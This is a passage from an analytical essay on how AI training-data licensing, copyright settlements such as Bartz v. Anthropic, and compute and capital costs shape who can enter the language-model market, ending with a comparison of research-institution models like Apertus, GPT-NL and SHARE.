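Most of these figures come from press reports about private contracts, so they show the range of prices better than the typical price. News Corp may get ten times as much a year from Meta as the publisher of the *Times of India* gets from OpenAI. Some large deals stay secret for a while. In the newsletter *Pay Us for Our Content*, White (2026) links to a report that Google had quietly made a €40 million deal with the Belgian publisher Mediahuis.

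People Inc., an American magazine publisher, describes its Meta licence as an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". A flat fee suits a buyer with many users. A $5 million licence would cost five cents per user for a company with 100 million users, but $100 per user for a start-up with 50,000. To compete, the start-up would need a much lower price, which the publisher may have no reason to offer.

The best-known sellers have licensed their content to more than one buyer. Condé Nast and News Corp have each licensed to both OpenAI and Meta, Reddit to OpenAI and Google, and the Associated Press to OpenAI and Anthropic. These deals are reasonable evidence that exclusive contracts are not widespread, at least in news. But all of these buyers are among the largest AI companies.

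British figures show the same pattern. The UK government cites research that found about 14 major deals in 2024 in which the content provider had a British parent company. Four American AI companies made all of them. The count includes only reported deals, so it probably misses small ones, such as a start-up paying £20,000 for a trade magazine's archive. It may also reflect which companies wanted this kind of data in 2024, as well as which could afford it. Still, the government found that most reported deals are between large right holders and large developers, and that it's often unclear whether freelance writers and photographers get any of the money.

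### Paying for access

Sag doubts that any of these deals is only about copyright permission to train. Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts and couldn't sue an AI company for infringing it. It can sell reliable access to the posts because it started requiring crawlers to get its authorisation first. News publishers sell access to paywalled articles and the right to show summaries of them in a chatbot's answers.

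Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, also thinks training is becoming a smaller part of such deals (The Media Copilot, 2026, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*). Yahoo recently became the first customer of a collective licence that pays publishers partly according to how much of their content an AI product uses in its answers (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*).

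This limits what any copyright exception can do. A developer that pays for a login or a data feed would still have to pay if Parliament made all training lawful. So would a university, because its research exceptions depend on lawful access. The news deals therefore probably affect who can sell a chatbot that discusses current events more than who can train a frontier model.

### Why small deals rarely happen

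Sag points out that any one book or post adds almost nothing to a large model. If a novel is worth $10 to a developer, a deal that requires an hour of a lawyer's time on each side isn't worth making. A contract for 100,000 novels might take months to negotiate and still cost very little per novel. Developers therefore look for sellers with large catalogues, such as Getty, which claims 625 million assets, or Universal, which owns the publishing rights to more than five million songs.

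Finding out who can license a work can cost more than the work is worth. Carrier and Slater note in *Worried About AI Monopoly?* (2025) that there is no official register of all copyright works and their owners, and that most books still in copyright are out of print. Decades-old publishing contracts may not make clear whether the author or the publisher can license AI training. On a local newspaper's website, each reader owns the copyright in their own comments.

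Smaller buyers don't face much lower costs for making a deal either. Peukert lists negotiating a large content agreement, auditing it and fitting the data into a training system, all of which take specialised staff. A company spending $50 million a year on content can spread the cost of those staff over many deals. For a company with $500,000 to spend, legal fees could take a large share of the budget before it buys any content.

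Some of the largest developers can avoid these negotiations for a lot of their data. Meta's and Google's terms of service let them train on much of what people post to Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, each of which has more than a billion users. Abbott and Marar reply in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* that anyone can scrape public posts, but doing so is becoming riskier. YouTube's terms now restrict training by outside companies, and Reddit is suing the search company Perplexity for allegedly obtaining Reddit posts through other firms' scrapers. A judge has let that case proceed, finding it plausible that Perplexity conspired to get around Reddit's access controls.

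### Refusing a competitor

A start-up that can afford a licence may still be refused one, as Ross Intelligence was when it approached Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters. Carrier and Slater expect more refusals, because established companies are often bad at backing inventions that threaten their existing business. Film studios, for example, fought the video recorder, although home video later earned them more than cinemas did.

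Carrier and Slater also worry about uses that matter to society but bring in little revenue, such as models trained for biomedical research. A publisher might leave a licence request for such a use unanswered rather than refuse it. This is one of the better arguments for a research exception, which would let researchers proceed without waiting for permission.

Abbott and Marar think owners have good reason to sell to big and small firms alike, because copying data doesn't use it up and a publisher can sell the same archive repeatedly. Their argument seems right for a publisher whose customers don't compete with it, and the repeated sales by News Corp and Condé Nast fit it. It is less convincing for Thomson Reuters, which stood to lose subscribers to Ross. A publisher may also decide that a small customer isn't worth the trouble, even if that customer doesn't compete with it.

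Peukert worries that a contract can exclude rivals without being formally exclusive. For example, competitors are worse off if one developer gets new articles an hour early, or gets a volume discount that smaller developers can't reach. The deals above could include such terms, but outsiders usually can't check because the terms are confidential.

Some publishers license their work to large technology companies while suing smaller ones. CNN has deals with Meta and Google and is suing Perplexity. News Corp has deals with Meta and OpenAI and is suing Brave, a small browser company that it accuses of scraping its articles and selling them to AI companies. But publishers also sue large companies. USA Today's publisher has a deal with Meta and is suing OpenAI, and the Brazilian newspaper *Folha* sued OpenAI and then settled by signing an agreement with it. A lawsuit can therefore start a negotiation,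 but only if the defendant can afford to stay in court long enough.

### Data that newcomers can't copy again

The older companies collected much of their data when fewer people objected. The UK government has cited an estimate that 79% of the top news websites now have some protection against AI scraping. A developer that crawled those sites years ago may still have the articles, or at least a model trained on them. A new developer that respects the blocks has to pay for the same articles or leave them out.

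Books are the clearest example. Google has spent hundreds of millions of dollars scanning 40 million of them. Anthropic hired the former head of partnerships for that project and scanned books itself, which cost "tens of millions of dollars", according to court documents quoted by the copyright blog Copyhype (2025). It treated even the existence of the dataset as a trade secret. Carrier and Slater conclude that a strict rule against pirate libraries strengthens Google, since every newcomer would have to scan millions of books for itself.

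That advantage should weaken over time for material that goes out of date. Peukert describes an experiment in which personalised news recommendations lost all their benefit after a day and a half without new data on what the reader had clicked. The experiment is of little relevance to pretraining, because a language model's knowledge of English grammar lasts much longer. It is more relevant to a chatbot that answers questions about current events, which can't rely on a ten-year-old archive for today's news. In that market, the company with a continuing licence has the advantage, even if a competitor scraped the web first.

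Newcomers that weren't in business in 2019 can get older web text from Common Crawl, whose free archive includes pages collected before many publishers began blocking AI companies. A European developer would still have to work out which opt-outs apply to those pages.

### The *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement

Anthropic paid far more to settle claims over pirated books than it had spent on scanning printed ones. After Judge Alsup ruled against the company over its pirated library, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 books, about $3,000 each. The plaintiffs' lawyer Justin Nelson called the settlement "the largest known copyright recovery in history", AP (2026) reported.

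The settlement covers far fewer books than the at least seven million pirated copies that Anthropic downloaded. Some copies were duplicates, and many books did not meet the settlement's legal requirements, including a standard identifying number and timely registration with the US Copyright Office. The terms are in *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

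The $3,000 per book settles right holders' claims over Anthropic's past downloading and copying, including copying for training. It isn't a licence, and right holders can still sue over anything Claude has produced and anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025. A competitor can't assume that paying $3,000 would get it the right to use a book.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. By then, right holders had claimed 91.3% of the books. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.5 million. That leaves roughly $3,127 for each claimed book, according to a calculation quoted in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

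There have been several appeals. Two law firms want a share of the attorney fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. A right holder has also challenged the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. The official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, nonetheless lists the first payments for the week of 23 November, at about 70% of each award. About 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own lawsuits.

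Here too, the owners of large catalogues receive the most. An author and publisher normally split the money for a book equally, unless the author has recovered the rights. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list and can expect about $21 million, while an author with one book can expect about $1,500. Carrier and Slater predicted that publishers and lawyers would take more than 60% of the total, but their share should be closer to half now that the legal fees have been cut.

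### Who could pay such a bill

Anthropic can afford its $1.5 billion settlement. It agreed to pay in four instalments, two of $300 million and two of $450 million, with the last due in September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. Its IPO then brought the last payment forward, according to the title of Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). The whole settlement is less than 2% of the $81.3 billion in that title.

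Very few other independent developers could have paid $1.5 billion at a similar stage. Abbott and Marar report that by March 2024 Anthropic had raised $5 billion, Aleph Alpha $641 million, Mistral $553 million, Cohere $435 million and AI21 Labs $321 million. The bill would have been more than double what any of the last four had raised. Some have raised much more since, but they would have had to survive the lawsuit first. Stability AI was worth roughly $1 billion when Stable Diffusion became well known.

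A company's liability can be out of all proportion to its size because downloading books costs little, although a smaller company might have copied fewer books and owed less. Researchers built a dataset called Books3 from about 170,000 books taken from unauthorised sources, and anyone with a decent internet connection could have downloaded it. At $3,000 a book, the bill would be about $510 million if every title qualified.

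Fighting the case might have cost Anthropic more than settling. American courts can award from $750 per work up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the books in the Anthropic settlement, damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic could afford to settle to avoid that uncertainty. A start-up usually can't, although lawyers who hope to be paid from the proceeds also have less reason to sue a start-up with no money.

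Developers can avoid this cost by not using pirated books. In Alsup's view, American law allows them to buy printed copies and scan them, which cost Anthropic tens of millions of dollars. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but a university department or a five-person company could not. In Britain the start-up would also need a licence, and for most of those books nobody offers one at a published price.

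### Does licensing concentrate the market?

Peukert thinks licensing will concentrate both sides of the market, with a few publishers selling to a few AI companies, and that each deal will make it harder for the next developer to enter. A company with better data attracts more users, and what it learns from them improves its product. Creators who receive none of the money may put their work behind paywalls, which leaves less free material for small developers. Peukert prefers a statutory or collective licence open to every developer. He belongs to two German royalty-collecting societies that might gain from such a system, but his point about fixed costs is still a good one.

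Sag's more basic objection is that news deals, which he compares to cherries on a sundae, can supply only a small part of the text needed to train a model like Llama 3. He calculates that *The New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train it, and that even a hundred publishers of that size would need more than 3,000 years. The rest of the web belongs to millions of people who have no agent or catalogue and often don't know that they own anything worth licensing.

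If Sag is right, requiring a licence for every work wouldn't reserve frontier training for the richest companies, because even they couldn't license enough works. They would train in a country without that requirement. The rule would still hurt companies that couldn't move, but very little of that harm would come from the price of a News Corp licence.

Abbott and Marar, who work at or write for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, conclude that data isn't currently a barrier to entry. Part of their disagreement with Peukert is over what counts as a barrier. They count a cost as one only if it delays entry and the delay leaves consumers worse off than a rule meant to fix it would. By that definition, a $50 million licence might not be a barrier even if it kept out every start-up in Europe. But who can build a frontier model depends on whether developers can pay for the licence,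 even if its cost doesn't meet that definition.

Abbott and Marar's best evidence is that 17 laboratories had models better than OpenAI's GPT-4 by November 2024, little more than a year after GPT-4 had a commanding lead. So OpenAI's head start in data didn't stop others from catching up. But Abbott and Marar also say that many leading models trained on public data scraped from the internet. Their evidence therefore shows that newcomers can catch up when they can take most of their data for free. Probably far fewer would have caught up if they had needed a licence for everything, but we don't know how many.

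Abbott and Marar also treat data as a capital cost like any other, which a promising company can ask investors to cover. That is reasonable for a start-up raising hundreds of millions of dollars, but a university or nonprofit can't raise money this way because it has no shares to sell.

Copyhype's reply to Carrier and Slater argues that stronger rights would help newcomers. Scraping and cleaning data is expensive even when the data is free to copy, and the biggest companies already do it best. If owners could sell their data with confidence, other firms would compete to offer ready-made datasets at different sizes and prices. Copyhype quotes the law professor Jonathan Barnett, who argues that without such rights only large integrated companies can afford to produce good data, because they can fund it from their other businesses.

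Copyhype also blames the AI companies for the lack of a proper licensing market. Meta looked into licensing books and gave up after finding them on a pirate site. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog". The market might have grown if the richest buyers had tried to use it, so the small number of licences today doesn't prove that a larger market is impossible.

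This argument works best for specialist models. A start-up building a tool for radiologists may need material from only a few medical publishers and some hospital records. It might prefer to pay for a cleaned dataset with the rights already settled, which could save it a year of work. Its main worry would be a supplier that also sells a competing tool, a problem Ross faced. A developer of a frontier model needs far more text than any such supplier could offer, and greater confidence in property rights would not identify an owner for every abandoned web page.

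Standard contracts could make smaller deals cheaper. *The New York Times* is among the publishers that have joined SPUR, a coalition seeking common standards for AI licences, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. If those standards include a price list for small companies, a start-up could sign a licence quickly. But if they mainly help publishers hold out for more money, start-ups will go without licences that Meta will still buy.

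## The cost of data beside computing power, staff and capital

A price list for small companies would get a start-up into the market only if the start-up could also pay for everything else a model needs. How much an exception lowers the entry barrier therefore depends on a developer's data costs relative to its other costs, and on how the developer expects to make its money back.

### A condition for entry

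Suppose a developer is deciding whether to build a model. Let V be the revenue it expects, C the cost of computing power, S the cost of staff and other expenses, and D the cost of data, meaning licences plus expected liability. The developer enters the market if

V ≥ C + S + D

Expected liability is the chance of losing a lawsuit multiplied by the cost of losing it. A 10% chance of a bill the size of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement adds $150 million to D. Revenue arrives later than the costs, so investors will value a dollar of V at less than a dollar spent today.

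Suppose two developers each face a data bill of $300 million. That amount isn't outlandish. The UK government cites a report that HarperCollins's deal with Microsoft pays authors $2,500 per book. At that rate, $300 million would pay for 120,000 books.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, staff and other costs (C + S) | $3 billion | $50 million |
| Data (D) | $300 million | $300 million |
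| Total | $3.3 billion | $350 million |
| Data as a share of the total | 9% | 86% |
| Revenue needed if an exception removed the whole data bill | $3 billion | $50 million |

The exception changes the large developer's decision only if the developer expects to earn between $3 billion and $3.3 billion. If it expects to earn $5 billion, it will build the model either way, and the exception saves it $300 million. With the exception, the small developer needs one-seventh as much revenue, so the exception could easily determine whether it enters the market.

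The example probably exaggerates the contrast, because a company with $50 million would buy less data or build a narrower model rather than try to license 120,000 books. But its data costs wouldn't shrink in proportion to its budget, since legal fees are much the same for a small deal as for a large one, and a general-purpose model needs a wide range of text whoever builds it.

An exception also rarely removes all of D, because it doesn't cover paid access. If $100 million of D is for access, the exception saves the large developer 6% of its total costs and the small one 57%.

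### What a noncommercial condition does to revenue

Suppose the small developer expects $200 million in revenue. If it must license everything, its costs are $350 million and it stays out. An exception open to companies cuts its costs to $50 million, so it enters. A noncommercial exception cuts its costs by the same amount, but the developer can't sell the model, so it has no revenue and stays out.

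A noncommercial exception therefore helps only developers who are not funded by customers. For a university or public institute, V is the amount a government or donor will pay for the model to exist. A $50 million grant would cover the small project, but the large one would need $3 billion, with no prospect of recovering any of it.

The EU's research exception has a similar effect because it limits who may use it. A qualifying research organisation may have some income, but it can't easily offer venture capitalists a return on a $3 billion investment.

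A company might earn money from a model that a university trained and released, but that doesn't help the university pay for the chips unless the company contributes beforehand. A company that contributes can't count on exclusive use of the model.

### What frontier developers spend

People most often quote the cost of the final training run, which produces the finished model. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates of this cost from the research institute Epoch AI up to July 2026. The most expensive known run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as the run for OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The estimates count electricity and hardware wear during the run, and cover only some models. An older Epoch AI study, which used the same method on 45 frontier models, found that the cost had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year.

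A $300 million data bill is large compared with the cost of final training runs, but much smaller compared with all of a developer's research computing. Before a final run, a developer also uses computing to test ideas on small models, generate artificial data and train models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. A $300 million data bill would be 38% of the combined cost of data and final runs, but 6% of the combined cost of data and all research and development computing.

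Company-wide accounts give a better idea of C and S. The table uses Epoch AI's breakdown for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. The last two are Chinese developers that published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Anthropic's figures are less certain because they come from press reports of its projections in late 2025. The last row adds the hypothetical $300 million to each company's expenses.

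| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Computing for research and training | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Computing to serve customers | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff and other expenses | $2.9 billion | $134 million | $120 million |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
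| Share taken by an extra $300 million for data | 3% | 49% | 49% |

None of these breakdowns has a separate line for data. Computing took 57% of MiniMax's expenses, 62% of Z.ai's and 70% of Anthropic's. For the two Chinese companies, Epoch AI also separates staff from the remaining expenses, which were $86 million at MiniMax and $48 million at Z.ai. Unless the companies recorded data licences under another heading, they can't have spent more than these amounts on licences, and the amounts presumably also include things like offices and marketing.

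Anthropic's costs have since grown. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's share prospectus disclosed computing costs of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, less than a third of which went on serving customers. In the third quarter the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, as You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The $1.5 billion settlement would cover about two weeks of spending at the third-quarter rate.

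The 2023 figures also support newcomers' complaints about data. An extra $300 million that year would have been about 41% of Anthropic's combined bill for data and computing. Today's leading independent developers collected much of their data while they were still fairly small, when a rule that costs them almost nothing now might have slowed them down.

Anthropic can afford these sums because V has grown as well. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. A developer with that much money can treat a licence as an ordinary expense.

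### Raising the money

MiniMax spent about six times what it earned in the period the table covers, and Z.ai spent nearly twelve times what it earned. They could do this because investors expected much higher revenue later. This supports Abbott and Marar's view of data as an ordinary capital cost.

Their argument that large capital requirements aren't a barrier has a condition, however. Capital markets must work efficiently and without high levels of uncertainty. Unlicensed training data creates a lot of uncertainty. An investor can look up the price of renting chips, but nobody can predict with much confidence what an American court will decide about a particular dataset in four years.

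A clear exception might therefore help a start-up raise money even if it had never intended to buy licences. The exception would have to cover commercial use, because a research exception gives the investor certainty only about a model that the company can't sell.

### Who owns the chips

Newcomers can rent computing power to train models instead of building data centres. According to Tully, Anthropic's capital spending was just $482 million in the first half of 2026 because it rented most of its computing power. OpenAI mostly rents too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest went to other work, such as recommending posts and running smaller models,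 so a new developer could in principle get plenty of chips by outbidding their current users.

The ownership of those chips is much more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its data on chip sales doesn't capture every owner, but the upward trend is clear enough. Four of the five also develop their own AI models.

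A developer that rents computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft depends on its competitors. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that these companies could put their own computing needs first and could learn about its plans from its orders (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A university spin-out has more reason to worry about this than Anthropic, which has $122 billion. Rental prices for AI chips also rose by about 30% in early 2026.

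The largest customers can reserve computing capacity years ahead. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future computing and infrastructure. Tully adds up the contracts differently and gets $630 billion, and notes that Anthropic can't cancel the contracts that make up 70% of that total. Few newcomers could persuade a supplier to accept a promise like that. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Spending $300 million on data would add 0.6% to that.

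Building a data centre is even harder than renting computing power. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the biggest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in AI that year. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned capital spending of as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). At that rate, they would spend $300 million about every three and a half hours.

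Much of this money pays for capacity that they rent out or use for other products, so it isn't the price of entering the frontier model market. But the spending still makes it seem unlikely that free data alone would let a newcomer challenge them.

### The estimate that data is 1% of investment

The UK government has tried to measure data's share across the whole industry by comparing the global market for AI training datasets with total global investment in AI. In 2024, the dataset market's revenue was £2.2 billion, equal to around 1% of the £197 billion invested. The government concludes that data isn't the most significant cost of producing AI, and names research staff, hardware and energy as the main ones. It makes this point while arguing that the cost of data doesn't seem to have much effect on what users pay for AI.

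The conclusion is probably right, but the 1% understates how much data developers use and what it costs them to get it. The dataset market's revenue includes only sales. It doesn't change when a developer scrapes a billion web pages without paying for them, or when Meta trains a model on Facebook posts, although a competitor might pay a great deal for the same posts.

The 1% also leaves out the work that developers do on data themselves, such as scanning books and cleaning the text. Company accounts record the people who do this work under staff and the computers that filter the data under computing, and the entry condition includes these costs in S and C. This is convenient for measuring what copyright adds, but it makes the 1% a poor measure of the total cost of data.

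The government's figure also leaves out the cost of lawsuits. It counts investment in many companies that build applications and never train a large model, which makes data's share look smaller than it would be for model developers. The dataset figure may also be too high because it may include companies unaffected by copyright disputes, such as one that sells carmakers labelled photographs of road signs and owns all the rights in them.

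A more basic problem is that the 1% figure reflects what developers spent when most of them paid for very little of their data. An exception is worth however much it lowers a developer's data bill, and nobody has observed the bill for a frontier model without one. If the dataset market had been ten times as large in 2024, it would still have been about 11% of that year's investment. But that figure is an average, and a poor guide to the share a developer with $50 million would spend on data.

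Data could also take a larger share of costs in future. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports leading researchers' claims that developers have already used up the high-quality public text. One of Epoch AI's projections puts that point between 2026 and 2032. After that, more of the useful new text would be in private archives, whose owners can charge for it.

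Abbott and Marar expect AI-generated data to help meet the demand, and think future developers will build more specialised models that need less data. However, Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that AI-generated data can fully replace human writing in pretraining, although mixing the two can sometimes make training five to ten times faster.

Even if data does become more expensive, exceptions won't necessarily become more valuable, since they don't open private archives.

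### Companies' share of notable models

Copyright exceptions have generally given universities the strongest legal position, but companies produce nearly all the best-known models, which suggests that the cost of permission is not the main obstacle. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models released in 2025, using a list that Epoch AI compiles.

| Source | Notable models in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
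| Industry | 87 | 91.6% |
| Industry and academia together | 5 | 5.3% |
| Academia | 1 | 1.1% |
| Other | 2 | 2.1% |

OpenAI had 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Tsinghua University contributed to four and the University of Illinois to three. Only one model came from academia alone, so most of the universities' models must have been joint projects, in which a partner company can supply the chips.

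Industry's share has grown steadily over the past decade. During those years Britain had its research exception, the EU adopted one, and American universities had a stronger claim to fair use than companies did. The exceptions didn't stop the academic share from falling. They may have slowed the decline, and we can't observe what would have happened without them, but the timing is consistent with universities falling behind because computing became too expensive.

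The count is only a rough guide to who trains frontier models. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, using criteria that include historical importance and citations, so a notable model needn't be a frontier model. Universities may also have produced useful models that aren't on the list. Still, the list probably doesn't omit a university model as capable as those of the leading companies.

### Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot

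Mistral, in Paris, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot all came close to the frontier with much less money than the American leaders. This seems to contradict the idea that computing and capital decide who can compete. Perhaps C is smaller than the largest companies' spending suggests, and D matters more.

Mistral had raised $553 million by March 2024, roughly what OpenAI spent on final training runs that year and about a ninth of OpenAI's research computing bill. But it may cost more to stay near the frontier than to get near it once. Stanford HAI counts one notable model from France in 2025, compared with four from DeepSeek and three from Moonshot.

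The Chinese companies have kept up better. In a summary of Stanford HAI's report, Quartz says Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, although private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Total investment in China is harder to measure, because government funds have also put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. The remaining gap also varies with the task. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks in October was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

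The spending of Z.ai and MiniMax gives an idea of what it costs to follow at that distance. Denain and Wu put Z.ai's research computing at $216 million and MiniMax's at $141 million for a twelve-month period ending in 2025. They estimate that only about $27 million and $32 million of that, respectively, went on the final training runs of released models. These sums are large for a university but far below the billions that OpenAI and Anthropic spend.

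Followers can save money because the leaders have already tried many ideas that don't work. They can read published papers, study how a rival's model behaves, or learn that something is possible. They can also train on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude this way, more than it accused DeepSeek or Moonshot of extracting.

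If followers skip failed experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their research computing. Denain and Wu found that the share was 10% at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, but MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. These figures are weak evidence either way because they cover only three companies and have wide margins of error.

Distillation complicates the case for exceptions because it reduces the cost of data as well as computing power. A company that trains a model on Claude's answers gets some of the benefit of the books Claude was trained on without copying or licensing them. But someone else has to train Claude first. The followers' low costs therefore show that a developer can get near the frontier cheaply once others have paid to advance it, but not that the same budget would be enough to lead.

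The success of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral doesn't show that a research exception would produce more companies like them either. DeepSeek and Moonshot had no general text and data mining exception in China, and Mistral, as a company, could rely in its own right only on the EU's general exception.

Copyright seems to matter more for these companies, just behind the frontier, than for those at it. If Z.ai had needed to pay $300 million for data in the first half of 2025, its expenses would have almost doubled. Investors might have refused to cover that for a company with $27 million in revenue. A noncommercial exception would have spared Z.ai the payment, but it would have had to give up that revenue and the later sales that persuaded people to invest.

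## What research institutions have built, and the safety research it allows

A noncommercial condition burdens universities and public institutes less than it burdens a company like Z.ai, and several of these institutions have now trained language models from scratch. All of those models are far from the frontier, and only one of the projects below openly relies on the EU's research exception.

### Four models and where their data came from

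The largest is Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, a collaboration between the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Researchers trained the first version on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages and released it in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report, describes how they removed pages from the archived web data they used if the website had since blocked popular AI crawlers. A research organisation in the EU could have ignored the blocks. But the Swiss team wanted businesses to use Apertus too, and companies that supply a model in the EU need a policy for respecting opt-outs.

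An update, Apertus 1.5, came out on 24 July 2026, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* reports 4 trillion tokens of additional training for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one. Training used 4,096 Nvidia chips over six months, according to LM Studio's *Apertus v1.5*. That is up to 18 million chip-hours if every chip ran the whole time.

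Ibrahim (2026) reports in Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that people downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, but that it remains weak on some important tasks. According to the article, the original 70-billion-parameter model is well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Version 1.5 has narrowed the gap with commercial models, though its developers aren't trying to close it completely. "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies," one of them, Imanol Schlag, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

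OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit that publishes the model's training data and code as well as its weights. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) classes OLMo among models trained on unlicensed text, so in the United States it would depend on fair use. It also notes that an open licence on a web dataset covers only the collection. The people who wrote the individual pages keep their copyright.

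The Dutch research organisation TNO is building the language model GPT-NL with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, an IT cooperative of universities and other institutions. The developers use only data for which they have explicit permission (Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase*, 2026) or text whose copyright has expired, some of it from the Dutch national library (CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL*, 2026). The association of Dutch news publishers agreed to license its members' articles, which TNO expected to double the project's supply of high-quality Dutch text (*Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL*, 2025).

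Publishers receive part of GPT-NL's revenue. Those that leave the project are still paid until a new version comes out, because the team can't retrain the model each time a publisher withdraws. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports that GPT-NL already beats older models such as GPT-3 (2020) at summarising text.

Asking permission limited how much text the developers could get. GPT-NL (2026), a presentation by the project, puts the dataset at about 540 billion tokens, less than 4% of what the first Apertus used. The team trained a 26-billion-parameter model on it three times over, using 88 Nvidia chips for about six weeks each time.

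GPT-NL, like PLLuM and SOOFI, had a commercial reason not to use the EU's research exception. Its team planned to license the model commercially, and the project's subsidy requires it to recover its operating costs. Open Future nevertheless names GPT-NL as the kind of public project that could rely on the exception.

Open Future's other example is the National Library of Norway. National libraries are well placed to train models because they hold large collections of books and newspapers, many of them digitised. Commercial developers may see little profit in a model for a language with few speakers. Norway isn't in the EU, so Norwegian law determines whether its library can copy works for training. In Germany, a legal opinion for the library association concluded that libraries may use their own collections to train a model that analyses those collections, but only for noncommercial research.

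The fourth model is SHARE, a specialist model for the social sciences and humanities from researchers at Erasmus University Rotterdam and the Open University in Britain. The table's computing row shows each model's parameter count multiplied by the number of tokens it processed, since the computing needed for training grows roughly in proportion to both.

| | Apertus 1.5 | OLMo 2 (smaller version) | GPT-NL | SHARE |
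|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for using the data | Openly available data, without sites that block AI crawlers | Unlicensed text, probably under fair use | Permission, or expired copyright | EU research exception, with some agreements |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 7 billion | 26 billion | 14 billion |
| Tokens processed | 17 trillion | 4 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 96 billion by April 2026 |
| Computing, if SHARE's is 1 | About 900 | About 20 | About 30 | 1 |
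| Who may use the weights | Anyone, including companies | Anyone, including companies | Those who request them and accept a controlled licence | Noncommercial users |
| Performance | First version well behind similar-sized open-weight models | Slightly behind SHARE on a test of academic text | Ahead of GPT-3 at summarising | Slightly behind Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, on the same test |

GPT-NL is also cheap by commercial standards. TNO's *GPT-NL* gives the model's budget as €13.5 million. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every few hours in the third quarter of 2026.

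### The terms attached to SHARE

*SHARE* (Gonçalves, de Jager and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on Wikipedia articles, old books from Project Gutenberg and many open-access academic papers. Some of the papers carry labels that forbid commercial use. A few publishers agreed to supply texts, but the team needed too many papers to ask every author, so it relied on the EU's research exception.

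The team then wrote its own licence for the model, which forbids commercial use and limits how people may use it to generate text. The licence also forbids distillation, because a company could otherwise get around the commercial ban by training its own model on SHARE's answers.

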